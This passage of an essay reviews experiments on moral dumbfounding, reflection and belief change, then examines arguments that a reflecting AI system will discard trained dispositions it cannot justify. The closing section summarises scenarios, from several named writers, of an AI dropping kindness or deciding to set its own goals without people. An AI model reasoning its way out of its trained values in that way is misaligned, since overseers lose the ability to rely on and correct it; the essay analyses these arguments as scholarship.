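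One possible explanation for the failures is that people who take many online surveys already know the answer to the bat and ball problem, so it no longer makes them stop and think. Pereira therefore tried again with new problems, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (none, because it was Noah). He recruited 241 people and kept 160 after exclusions. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a student "rescue" of the experiment, apparently Pereira's, that also failed. The entry lists another failure from a 2018 project on experimental philosophy, though that may be the Attie and Knobe experiment under another name. The only success Pereira mentions is a 2014 study by Paxton and other colleagues. It used a different dilemma, and the statistics he gives for it imply a comparison of just 17 people.

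Even a successful replication would not have shown whether people abandon a moral judgment when they cannot justify it. Participants gave their verdicts only once, so the experiment tested which verdict people form when they are feeling careful, not whether they change an earlier one. The mother's choice also differs from the siblings' story because everyone can say what is wrong with smothering a baby. If reflection made people more willing to accept it, they would have been weighing one good reason against another, not reconsidering a judgment they had no reason for.

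### More time or more reasons

Other researchers have varied only how long people take. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people judged morally repugnant acts either under a time limit or after a forced delay. These manipulations are modest. The hurried group took an average of 7 seconds on the shorter questions and 21 on the longer ones, while the delayed group took 17 and 49. The two groups did not differ significantly in their judgments of the acts or in the moral values they professed.

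In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 1,102 people judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time under time pressure and 45.3% of the time after a delay. That difference could be chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if slow thought made people utilitarian. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on such dilemmas, describes the evidence for that effect as much less consistent than the usually cited studies suggest.

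*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who had to wait, and whom the researchers encouraged to deliberate, punished others more for failing to cooperate. They also did more of what the researchers call hypocritical punishment, which is punishing others for failing to cooperate when you have failed to do so yourself. So time to think doesn't necessarily make people's moral reactions milder or more consistent.

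How people use a few extra seconds may matter more than having them. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, consisting of 12 scenarios in four versions each. The versions differed in whether a moral norm forbade or required the act and, independently, in whether the act did more good or more harm.

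The four versions are meant to fix a weakness of the trolley problem. Someone who refuses to push the man may care about the norm against killing, may care little about the number of deaths, or may just prefer to do nothing, and her refusal looks the same in each case. Ng and colleagues separated these motives with a model that uses three probabilities. In the model, a person answers according to the consequences with probability *C*. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability *N*, and if she does neither, she favours inaction with probability *I*. The chance that she accepts an act that breaks a norm but does more good than harm is then *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The model describes patterns of answers and does not imply that anyone consciously thinks about norms.

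People who looked for reasons had a higher *N*, meaning that their answers depended more on what the norm required.

| Experiment | Go with your gut | Think about your intuitions | Think about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (165 people) | 0.40 | not tested | 0.49 |
| Second (249) | 0.56 | not tested | 0.62 |
| Third (503) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

People who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than people who went with their gut, by 0.36 to 0.54 standard deviations. Sensitivity to consequences (*C*) and the general preference for inaction (*I*) did not change consistently. In the third experiment, Ng and colleagues added a group who stopped to think about their intuitions, and this group was no more sensitive to norms than the gut group. The groups took about the same time, roughly 28 seconds per dilemma for the reasons group, so longer thought does not explain that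 group's greater sensitivity to norms.

Ng and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with the view that people produce reasons only to defend a verdict they have already reached. If that were true, asking people to think about reasons beforehand shouldn't change the verdict. The finding is also evidence against the simple view that moral norms are habits that weaken once a person asks what they are for. On that view, *N* should have fallen, but it rose in all three experiments.

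However, the people who thought about reasons knew they would have to explain themselves at the end, whereas the researchers told the other groups that they wouldn't. It is easier to tell a stranger that killing is wrong than to defend a killing on the grounds that it saves more lives, so some people may have chosen the answer they expected to be able to defend. The effect on any one answer was also small. In the third experiment, people who relied on intuition accepted breaking a norm in an average of 4.7 of the 12 dilemmas where doing so does more good than harm, and people who thought about reasons accepted it in 4.2. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, a news report on the work, says the researchers acknowledge another limitation. They didn't control which reasons people thought of, so it isn't clear whether people were thinking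 about the norms themselves or about the effects of breaking them.

The norms in these dilemmas are also easy to justify. Most people can say why one shouldn't kill or why one should help someone in danger. The experiments suggest that these norms hold up well when people reflect on them, but a taboo might hold up less well.

Reasons may also have more influence before people make a decision than after. Ng and colleagues describe an earlier series of studies by Stanley and other collaborators, in which people decided what to do in a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for their choice, against it, or both. Participants rarely changed their decision, even when all the reasons went against it. In a dumbfounding interview, people always give their verdict first, and most people had made up their minds about incest long before the interview.

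### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

It is hard to know whether people change their minds too little after hearing a good argument about incest, because it is unclear how much the argument should change them. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for a case with a clear standard. If a person forms a belief from evidence and then learns that all of it was made up, they should return to what they believed before. Royzman and colleagues used this study, the experiment with firefighters, to argue that people can't easily set their beliefs aside on request.

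In the first version, Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one who had failed in the job. They also read each man's answers to five problems that offered a risky option and a cautious one. Some students read that the successful man was the risk-taker, while others read that the failed one was. The students then wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and performance. Afterward, the researchers told most of them that the connection was invented, that other students had read the opposite, and that the researchers themselves did not know the truth.

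Finally, the students predicted, anonymously, how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new problems. Among students who had not been told that the case studies were invented, those who had read that risk-takers do well predicted that good firefighters would choose the risky option 42 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had read the opposite predicted that good firefighters would choose it 11 points less often. The two case studies had produced a 53-point gap between the groups. Among students who had been told that the case studies were invented, the gap was still 37 points, about 70% as large.

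The researchers then ran a second version, with 60 usable participants, in which only some students wrote an explanation. The table gives the same prediction, expressed as the percentage of risky choices by good firefighters minus the percentage by bad ones.

| | Had read that risk-takers do well | Had read that cautious people do well | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the evidence was invented | 42 | −39 | 81 |
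| Learned it after writing an explanation | 37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | 26 | −10 | 36 |

Students who had written an explanation kept about 84% of the difference after the evidence was gone, compared with about 45% for those who had not written one. Each figure comes from only ten students per version of the evidence, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant when the researchers combined all their measures.

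Explaining the connection seems to have given the students a second reason to believe it, one that did not depend on the cases. A student who has written that a good firefighter must brave danger to reach people trapped inside a building still has that thought when she learns that the two men never existed. This fits the students' later comments that they understood the cases were fictitious but felt this was largely irrelevant, because the connection they had explained seemed true anyway. One of them warned the researchers that the experiment would fail, since nobody would believe the opposite.

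Anderson and colleagues accept that a student could reasonably do this. Invented evidence might draw her attention to a real mechanism, or remind her of real cases she had forgotten. But the students who had read the opposite evidence were just as sure of the opposite conclusion, and they can't all have been right. If chance decides which case study a person reads, and she can explain either one just as easily, her explanation isn't much evidence that the belief is true.

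The students therefore kept their beliefs but had new reasons for them, which makes them poor examples of dumbfounding. The experiment does show how quickly people acquire new reasons. Someone who first condemned incest for one reason may think of several more while defending that reason, so that her judgment no longer depends on it by the time an interviewer refutes it.

This mechanism can't fully explain why taboos persist. If beliefs last mainly because people have explained them to themselves, then a judgment they have never had to explain should be the easiest to change. But people rarely explain why they think incest is wrong, and they still seldom change their minds within a session. Something else must sustain the judgment in those who can't find another reason for it.

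### When a verdict brings down a principle

Reflection can also bring a person's judgment into conflict with a principle they accept. If people should drop whatever they can't justify, it would seem that they should give up the judgment, because principles are what justify judgments.

Participants in Horne, Powell and Hummel's *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015) strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever produces the best result overall. In two experiments, they then considered a dilemma in which the overwhelming majority of people think it would be wrong to act on that principle. A standard example of such a dilemma is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs. Participants endorsed the principle less afterward, and still did several hours later.

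In this design, people can keep their judgment about the case unchanged while the principle gets weaker. One of the women whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed resolved her conflict in the same way, by deciding that breaking a norm could be wrong even if it hurt nobody. This makes sense if people treat firm judgments about particular cases as evidence, much as a birdwatcher who believes that all swans are white gives up that belief on seeing a black one, even if she can't explain why it is black.

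This evidence is limited for two reasons. People who refuse to kill the visitor normally have other principles available, such as respect for his rights, so their judgment may never have lacked support. They may also have held the utilitarian principle only weakly, despite rating it highly. It is easy to agree that one should do the most good before hearing about the surgeon, and a person who then adds an exception may only be saying what she would have said at the start if she had thought of it.

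Horne and colleagues show that moral beliefs can change quickly and that the change can outlast the session. Participants became less confident in a general statement after considering a single example. Haidt could say that the example worked by triggering an intuition. A defender of reasoning could answer that a counterexample is a good argument and that people were right to respond to it.

### What a few minutes can't show

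The longest interval in any of these experiments is several hours, and most participants had between a few seconds and two minutes for each question. Someone who can't answer a good argument against her view in that time has no reason to think it unanswerable. She has probably lost an argument before and thought of a reply later. If she keeps her verdict for the moment, she may only be waiting to see whether she thinks of one this time, and an experimenter who doesn't contact her again won't learn whether she was still waiting a month later.

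Brief sessions can also mislead in the other direction, because a person who softens her verdict on a questionnaire may return to the old one within days. Even a lasting effect might be too small to detect in a single session. In the larger Czech experiment, the strong argument about evolution had only a very slightly different effect from the weak one. If every good argument had an effect of that size and the effects accumulated, years of reading and discussion could reverse a judgment even though no single experiment would show it changing. But if each effect faded before the next argument, there would be no lasting change. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with an experiment that uses one argument and one rating.

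Participants also had nothing at stake. No one in these studies had a sibling in Julie and Mark's position or had to vote on a law. People in those situations may look harder for reasons and take more notice when they don't find any. They would also talk to other people, which is how Haidt expects most moral change to happen.

None of these experiments picked out people who lacked a reason and then followed them, which is the most serious gap. Researchers could find participants who condemn the siblings, believe the stipulations that rule out harm, and admit to having no reason. They could give half of them a week with the best arguments on both sides, then ask everyone for their verdict and reasons a month later. This would require a lot of screening because such people are rare. By the strictest criteria that McHugh and colleagues applied, nine people out of 502 qualified, so finding 100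 would mean screening about 5,600. If admitting to having no reason were enough to qualify, researchers would need to screen only about 560, but many of the 100 would then have reasons they had forgotten to mention. The available evidence on longer reflection comes from people who have thought about moral questions for years, such as trained philosophers, but they were not randomly assigned to do so.

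## What happens over years of study and public argument

Professional philosophers have spent years learning to examine their own judgments, and many of them teach the trolley problem. If reflection removes the values people can't justify, it should have affected philosophers more than most people. Societies also reconsider their moral views over decades of argument. Evidence from philosophers and societies is harder to interpret than an experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign who becomes a philosopher or when people grow up, but it covers far more time than a laboratory session.

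### Philosophers and the order of the questions

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether people's moral verdicts depend on the order in which they read two stories, an influence that no philosopher would defend as a reason. Some pairs were trolley cases. Others compared a drunk driver who gets home safely with one who kills somebody, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer your own. The order changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as it changed other people's.

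The order in which philosophers read the trolley stories also affected which principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. Among philosophers who read the milder story first, 62% endorsed a version of this doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the harsher one first.

In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, mostly by writing to American university departments. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem. The first was Switch, in which someone diverts a boxcar towards one person on a side track. The other was either Push, in which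 someone shoves a man into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops him there. Participants rated each on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Story | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, people on average thought it slightly good to divert the boxcar if they read that story first, and slightly bad if they had just judged a story in which a man is pushed or dropped. Philosophers showed about the same shift as everyone else.

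Half the participants were told to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the story and other ways of describing it. They spent about twice as long on the first trolley story as the others did, 98 seconds compared with 49. This reflection changed their answers. Only 39% gave both stories the same rating, compared with 54% of the others, and they judged Drop about 0.4 points more harshly. But the order of the stories influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

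Specialists were no less affected by the order of the stories. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two stories the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were also no less affected by the order.

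The study also tested framing, which is the effect of describing the same outcomes in different words. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the descriptions gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when the descriptions gave the number who would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

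One defence of the philosophers is that "200 people will be saved" could mean *at least* 200, which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second story people read, but people's answers to that story drifted towards what they had chosen in the first. They say the results surprised them, and they still suspect that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would be harder to sway. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings.

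### A bias that survives is not yet a value that survives

Like the people who condemn Julie and Mark, these philosophers kept something they couldn't justify, but their bias survived years of training because they never reflected on it. Each of them read the stories in only one order, so they couldn't see how the order had affected their answers. If someone had shown them, they would presumably have been embarrassed and tried to correct it.

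A dumbfounded person, by contrast, has looked for a reason and failed to find one, so only her disposition has survived being examined. The philosophers' results suggest that even expert reflection leaves a good deal undiscovered, so a person may keep many unsupported dispositions without ever having decided to.

The table also shows that the rating for Switch moved by a full point, while the rating for Push moved by 0.3. Condemning the push first made people stricter about the switch, but approving of the switch first did much less to soften their view of the push. The firmer judgment seems to have changed the weaker one, much as a firm verdict about the surgeon and his visitor weakened people's belief in a utilitarian principle. Most of the philosophers endorsed double effect, so they had a principle to cite and weren't dumbfounded. But the result does suggest that when two judgments conflict,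 people may revise the one they are less confident in.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Haidt is more pessimistic about the effects of philosophical training. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* reviews studies of how ethicists act, including one on how often ethics books go missing from academic libraries compared with other philosophy books. Haidt takes the results as support for his model, because if moral reasoning doesn't influence even professional ethicists, it is unlikely to influence anyone else. According to the paper, the results do count against some rationalist theories, but they also fit theories in which reasoning has an important role.

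Eating meat is a good test, because ethicists differ sharply from other academics about it. In a survey that Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The two groups were about equally likely to report eating it at their last evening meal. Years of study are therefore associated with a large difference in opinion but little difference in behaviour, although people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

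Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer removed that complication in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to a unit on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. In each unit, students read a philosophical article, could watch a related video and discussed the topic in a group for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of students in the meat unit agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity unit.

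The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. In both groups, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 included meat before the class. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same three researchers tested whether the video explained the effect. Some students watched footage of factory farms, while the rest only read and discussed the article. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and meat purchases again fell, with no detectable difference between the two groups. That makes it less likely that the first class worked only by upsetting students, though a written description of a factory farm can be upsetting too.

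A class can therefore change students' moral opinions and what they buy for lunch. Argument was more effective here than in the Czech experiments, but it was used for a different purpose. The article on meat gave students a new reason to condemn eating it, the suffering of animals, whereas the argument about incest was meant to remove people's reasons for condemning it. A student who stops buying burgers because of a new reason shows little about whether she would keep a judgment she could no longer justify. The purchase data also cover only a short period around the class, so the students may have gone back to burgers the following year.

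### Two judgments that collapsed

Opinions have changed much more over longer periods than any class has changed them. Since 1958, Gallup has asked Americans about marriage between black and white people. The General Social Survey, which University of Chicago researchers have run since 1972, includes a question on whether sex between adults of the same sex is wrong.

| View | Early figure | Later figure |
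|---|---|---|
| Approve of marriage between black and white people (Gallup) | 4% in 1958 | 94% in 2021 |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" (General Social Survey) | 11% in 1973 | 49% in 2014, and above half in later rounds |
| The law should recognize same-sex marriage (Gallup) | 27% in 1996 | 68% in 2025 |

Some people who disapproved will have learned to keep quiet about it, so the figures may exaggerate how much private feelings changed. Even so, few people in 1958 would have predicted such figures.

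Opinion may have shifted without reflection, as older people died and younger people with different views replaced them. A rough calculation shows that replacement can't fully explain the change in views on same-sex relations. In 1990, 13% of Americans said that such relations were not wrong at all. About two in five adults in 2014 had been too young for the 1990 survey. If all of these younger adults had approved, and nobody older had changed their mind, the total in 2014 would have been about 48%, just short of the actual figure. In reality, many younger adults disapproved, so a large number of older people must have changed their minds.

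Changes in the law can also lead people to change their views. When the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages. Only 20% approved a year later, and approval didn't pass half until the 1990s. Over those decades, people got used to a law that most of them disagreed with. By contrast, about 60% of Americans already supported same-sex marriage when the Court made it legal nationwide in 2015. That ruling can't have caused the change that came before it, although earlier decisions in individual states may have helped.

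That leaves argument and personal contact, which are hard to separate because people who come out to their relatives usually argue with them too. The timing suggests that argument alone doesn't explain the change. The argument that consenting adults should be free to do as they like if they harm no one was already familiar in 1973, yet approval of same-sex relations rose by only two points over the next 17 years. It then rose by 36 points in 24 years, as far more people came to know someone openly gay.

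Political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman separated the two influences in experiments published in 2020. Canvassers went to voters' doors to talk about transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. When the canvassers exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, the voters' attitudes softened, and the change lasted for months. When the canvassers used only arguments, the researchers detected no effect. Haidt would predict something close to this, since a story can lead listeners to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Imagining this is still a kind of reflection, though the voters are considering a person's life more than the logic of their own views.

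People gave reasons for opposing both interracial and same-sex marriage. The Virginia judge who convicted Richard and Mildred Loving, the couple in the 1967 case, wrote that God had put the races on separate continents because he did not intend them to mix. When Gallup asked opponents of same-sex marriage in 2012 why they opposed it, nearly half cited religion or the Bible. About a third said something closer to an unsupported declaration, such as that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Most opponents could therefore give a reason, and part of the change over the decades was that fewer people found those reasons convincing.

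### A taboo that held

Incest makes a useful comparison because chapter 18 of Leviticus forbids both incest and sex between men. Scotland's incest law rested on that chapter for more than 400 years, because an Act of 1567 wrote the Geneva Bible's version of it into the criminal law. In 1981 the Scottish Law Commission, the public body that proposes legal reforms, rejected religious doctrine as a reason for making incest a crime. All but one of the people and organizations who commented agreed that Leviticus should no longer be the basis of the law. Parliament replaced the old Act in 1986 but kept incest a crime, even though the law's original justification had been abandoned.

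The Commission returned to the subject in a January 2006 discussion paper and asked what good reasons there were for the offence. It pointed out that existing or proposed laws already covered rape, sex with children and abuse of trust within a family. The incest offence added only a ban on intercourse between closely related, consenting adults of opposite sexes, such as Julie and Mark.

The paper listed six arguments for keeping the offence and answered each. One was that incest destroys families. The Commission replied that adultery breaks up more. Another was the danger of genetic disorders. In reply, the paper quoted a Home Office review which noted that people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease can legally marry and have children. Two more were that the offence protects children and people whose consent is doubtful after years of abuse. The Commission thought a law on abuse of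 trust could protect them better.

The other relevant objection was simply that people find incest repugnant. The Commission answered that if they had a reason for their repugnance, they should state it so that others could assess it. If the repugnance was "based on no reason at all", the Commission found it "difficult to see what point is being made". The interviewer in the dumbfounding experiments posed the same challenge, but the Commission posed it to a whole country, and people had months to answer without a stranger watching them.

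The discussion paper received 82 responses across all its topics. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Rape and Other Sexual Offences* (2007), some respondents saw no need for a separate offence of incest and others were unsure, but the majority wanted to keep it. The Commission therefore proposed no change. It had asked people to explain why the offence should continue, but in its final discussion of incest it gave none of the majority's reasons.

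In the same report, the Commission recommended abolishing the remaining offences specific to homosexual conduct, on the principle that the law should punish kinds of wrong and not sexual orientation. Almost all respondents agreed. The consultation had covered two prohibitions rooted in Leviticus, and this one had lost nearly all its defenders while a majority still supported the other.

Nine years later, Richard Morris petitioned the Scottish Parliament to legalize incest between consenting adults over 21. He compared the treatment of such couples with the historical treatment of homosexuals. The petitions committee unanimously rejected his request on 26 January 2016, in less than a minute according to McHugh and colleagues. The BBC's *MSPs throw out petition on legalising adult incest* quotes the convener, Michael McMahon, calling the subject "abhorrent". Morris petitioned again that September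 and then a third time. The Herald's *MSPs reject third bid to decriminalise incest* reports that the last rejection took just over a minute.

McHugh and colleagues interpret this as politicians keeping a position without justifying it, and suspect that some of them would have been dumbfounded if pressed. That is possible, but the committee did give reasons. Its members said there was no public interest in the proposal, most people supported the law, and the Commission had looked at the matter in 2007. A committee with a long agenda can reasonably turn down a petition that nobody else has signed, whatever its members think about incest.

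Those grounds are still odd when traced back. The committee relied on the Commission's review, and the Commission relied on the majority of the people who wrote to it. If those people relied in turn on a general sense that incest is obviously wrong, everyone involved was relying on someone else's judgment. There may be a good reason behind these judgments, such as the damage to families, but neither the committee nor the Commission's final report gave it.

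### Whether badly supported judgments fall faster

Condemnation of incest might have lasted because there are better reasons for it than there were for condemning homosexuality. Attitudes toward affairs fit that explanation. About 70% of Americans told the General Social Survey in 1973 that it is always wrong for a married person to have sex with someone other than their spouse, and the share was somewhat higher in the 2010s. Americans became more relaxed about sex that betrays nobody but went on condemning affairs, where it is easy to say who gets hurt.

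Pontus Strimling and three colleagues tested the idea across many issues in *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change* (2019). They had people judge which kinds of argument support each side of a moral question, then compared the answers with 44 years of American polling. Positions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness gained support over time, among conservatives as well as liberals, and they gained it faster when the connection was stronger.

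This study is the closest anyone has come to measuring whether poorly supported judgments decline faster, and its results are encouraging for people who think public argument works. But people rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, and someone who grew up thinking same-sex relations were fine may find the arguments for them stronger for that reason. The study also measured which arguments are available to each side, not whether people on the losing side had their own reasons. A man who opposed same-sex marriage because of his religion had a reason, and it counts as a weakness in these results only because it wasn't about harm or fairness.

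Incest could fit the pattern too, since most people believe it does harm. But as in the case of Julie and Mark, they may believe this partly because they already condemn it. The incest taboo has also faced much less pressure than the others did. Most people know someone who is gay, but hardly anyone knows a brother and sister who have told their family they are a couple. Mass campaigns, court victories and years of dinner conversations changed minds about same-sex marriage, while the case for legalizing incest in Scotland came from one petitioner living in Australia. The taboo may have held because there are good reasons for it, or because so few people have had to justify it.

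To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, asking for both their verdicts and their reasons. They could then see whether those who had admitted to having no reason were the first to change their minds. Gallup can't do this because it questions a new sample each time.

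## The claim that AI systems will drop dispositions they cannot justify

People who condemn Julie and Mark can run out of reasons for their judgment. The dissolution claim is that an AI system in that position will give the judgment up. Several people who write about the dangers of AI have argued for something like this, but most of them hold a narrower view, and the human evidence is much less relevant to the narrower views than to the general claim.

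### Who makes the claim

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known writers who expect an AI to lose good traits when it reflects. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they argue that an AI will examine its traits using whatever preferences it has at the time. One of their examples is curiosity. An AI might acquire an impulse to explore because exploring tended to help it in training. Once the AI can calculate what a piece of information is worth, it no longer needs the impulse and may remove it, unless it has become attached to curiosity for its own sake. They think kindness is at similar risk. Elsewhere in the supplement, they write that any progress developers make towards humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon".

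In this argument, an AI keeps a trait if it wants to, whether or not it can justify the trait. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If this AI keeps making wrong predictions about experiments, it will probably see this as a flaw, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But when it examines its desire for enormous cheesecakes, it finds that the desire leads to enormous cheesecakes, which is what it wants.

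Soares has also argued that a useful AI would have to examine its aims. Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) summarizes their exchange about AI systems that do scientific research. Researchers often find that an approach is hopeless and have to ask what they wanted from it. Soares thinks this tends to lead them to question their broader aims too, so that someone who begins by rethinking her research plan may end up deciding that she never really cared about her original goal. One reader of the summary objected that few top scientists seem to have done much soul-searching. Another, who had once spent weeks trying to prove something that turned out to be false, agreed that research requires this kind of rethinking but thought it less central than Soares does.

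James Lucassen developed a similar idea into a four-step argument in his 2024 post *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*. An AI that works on long tasks needs to be able to "step back", that is, to drop an approach that isn't working and return to the goal behind it. This ability should spread to everything the AI does, because nearly every task exercises it. Lucassen's examples range from abandoning a proof technique to giving up on finding a light switch and fetching a phone torch. The best time to step back is whenever doing so would change what the AI does next. An AI that would behave differently if it examined its values always meets that condition, so it should end up examining them. Unless its developers have prepared its values for this, examining them will turn the AI away from what the developers intended.

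Lucassen is unsure about the argument because all four steps have to hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only about 41%. He also worries that humans are a counterexample, since they are bad at stepping back from their largest projects. A commenter replied that people usually step back after a failure, and that most life plans are easy enough to rarely fail, whereas an AI doing difficult research would fail constantly. Lucassen largely accepted this. He had started to answer that setbacks in his own research never made him question whether to do the research at all, then realized that this wasn't true. The later paper version of *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, which he wrote with three colleagues, reported that both stepping back and unstable preferences increased with scale in 2024 language models.

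A scenario in Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) comes closest to the claim that AI systems will drop dispositions they cannot justify. A well-behaved AI assistant finishes a task and asks itself why it was doing it. The answer is that a user asked. When it then asks why it follows users' requests, it finds only "I guess I just do that?" Herd thinks a system trained to reason carefully about its goals might treat this as a gap in its knowledge and look for the goal behind the habit. He doesn't claim to know what it would decide. It might conclude that it really does want to be helpful, harmless and honest, or that it can set its own goals without people. It might also see no point in asking, since adopting a different goal wouldn't help it achieve its current one.

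### The argument in four premises

None of these writers states the dissolution claim in its general form. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Training gives the system a disposition without giving it the reason for the disposition.
2. The system looks for the reason.
3. It finds none.
4. Agents drop what they cannot justify.

Any of the first three premises could be false. Developers can supply reasons, as Anthropic tries to do, and a system might never look for them. The third premise is also doubtful, because language models learn from human writing that includes most of what people have said in favour of honesty. A model that looks for a reason not to lie will find plenty, whatever its developers told it. Those reasons may have nothing to do with why the model is honest, but the same seems true of many people's reasons for condemning the siblings.

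The human evidence concerns only the fourth premise. A dumbfounded person already has the disposition, has looked for a reason for it and reports finding none, so the experiments show what at least one kind of agent does next.

Lucassen mentions one argument for the fourth premise, which he calls quick and dirty. He argues that an AI that can do original intellectual work must be good at seeing through illusions, so developers shouldn't bet on it keeping the particular ones they want it to have. This is convincing for false beliefs. If a model tells the truth only because it believes that users always detect lies, it may well start lying when it learns that they don't. But a disposition with no reason behind it doesn't have to involve a false belief, so there may be no illusion to see through. The cheesecake baker's bad predictions and its odd goal differ in the same way.

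Lucassen also describes a case that makes the premise feel right. He imagines that an evil mastermind rewires his brain overnight, and he wakes up convinced that his top priority is to build a giant mound of dirt. He hopes that about 48 hours later he would ask himself why he was doing this and find it harder and harder to carry on. I suspect most readers would hope the same of themselves. But Lucassen has many other goals that the digging would interrupt, and he says the pressure to stop would come from acting inconsistently with them. Someone who had loved building earthworks since childhood might have no better reason for it and would still happily continue.

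A more philosophical defence of the premise appeals to the origins of values. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge values on the basis of how they evolved, and *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments imply for giving AI systems the right values. An AI could apply a similar argument to its own values. It might notice that it disapproves of lying because developers rewarded honest answers, and that it would have approved of lying if they had rewarded lying. It might then conclude that its disapproval is no guide to whether lying is wrong.

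People sometimes drop a principle after discoveries like this, as some participants did when they realized that physical contact had swayed their judgments about killing. But many people know that natural selection gave them their love for their children because it helped to spread genes, and hardly any of them love their children less as a result. They also don't make spreading their genes their goal. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm and egg donor clinics. Learning where a value came from seems to undermine it mainly in people who object to the source because of another value they hold.

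This leaves the narrower premise that agents drop dispositions they can't justify *when those dispositions get in the way of something else they want*. This premise fits the dirt mound and the curiosity example, and it is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

### A counterexample and a forecast

One clear human case would be enough to refute the general premise. The best candidates from the dumbfounding experiments are the man who told Royzman and colleagues that his judgment contradicted his principles but changed neither, and the nine people who met the strictest criteria in the largest study by McHugh and colleagues. If even one of them lacked a reason and knew it, being able to reflect does not by itself make a mind drop what it can't justify.

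That result is useful, but it doesn't show what any particular AI system will do. A heavy smoker who lives to 100 refutes the claim that smoking kills every smoker, but his case is a poor guide to how long another smoker will live. Evidence about people can predict what AI systems will do only if those systems resemble people in whatever makes people keep judgments they cannot justify.

There is some reason to expect AI systems to resemble humans. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, pointed out that AI systems learn from human writing, so human ideas of good and bad are available to shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, shaped creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness, so fitness could not become a motive in this way. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems' motives will be strange.

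J Bostock is more pessimistic in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026). Bostock accepts that a model such as Claude currently behaves much like a decent person, because training has picked out a human-like character from the many that the model could imitate. But Bostock argues that people's values develop through experience and feeling, whereas a model becomes superhuman by solving huge numbers of maths and programming problems for reward. Bostock therefore expects the character to develop into something that no person would become. One commenter disagreed and predicted that the motives and quirks developers have strengthened in training will mostly persist. Neither had an experiment to settle it. So even if people reliably kept judgments without reasons, that would be only weak evidence that a more capable AI would do the same.

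### Too few cases and too little time

One objection to the human evidence is that most participants in these experiments may have had reasons for their judgments. By the strictest count, very few condemn the siblings without any reason. This badly weakens the forecast, because an estimate of how often people keep a judgment they have no reason for would be based on almost no one. The refutation still holds if at least one of the remaining cases is genuine.

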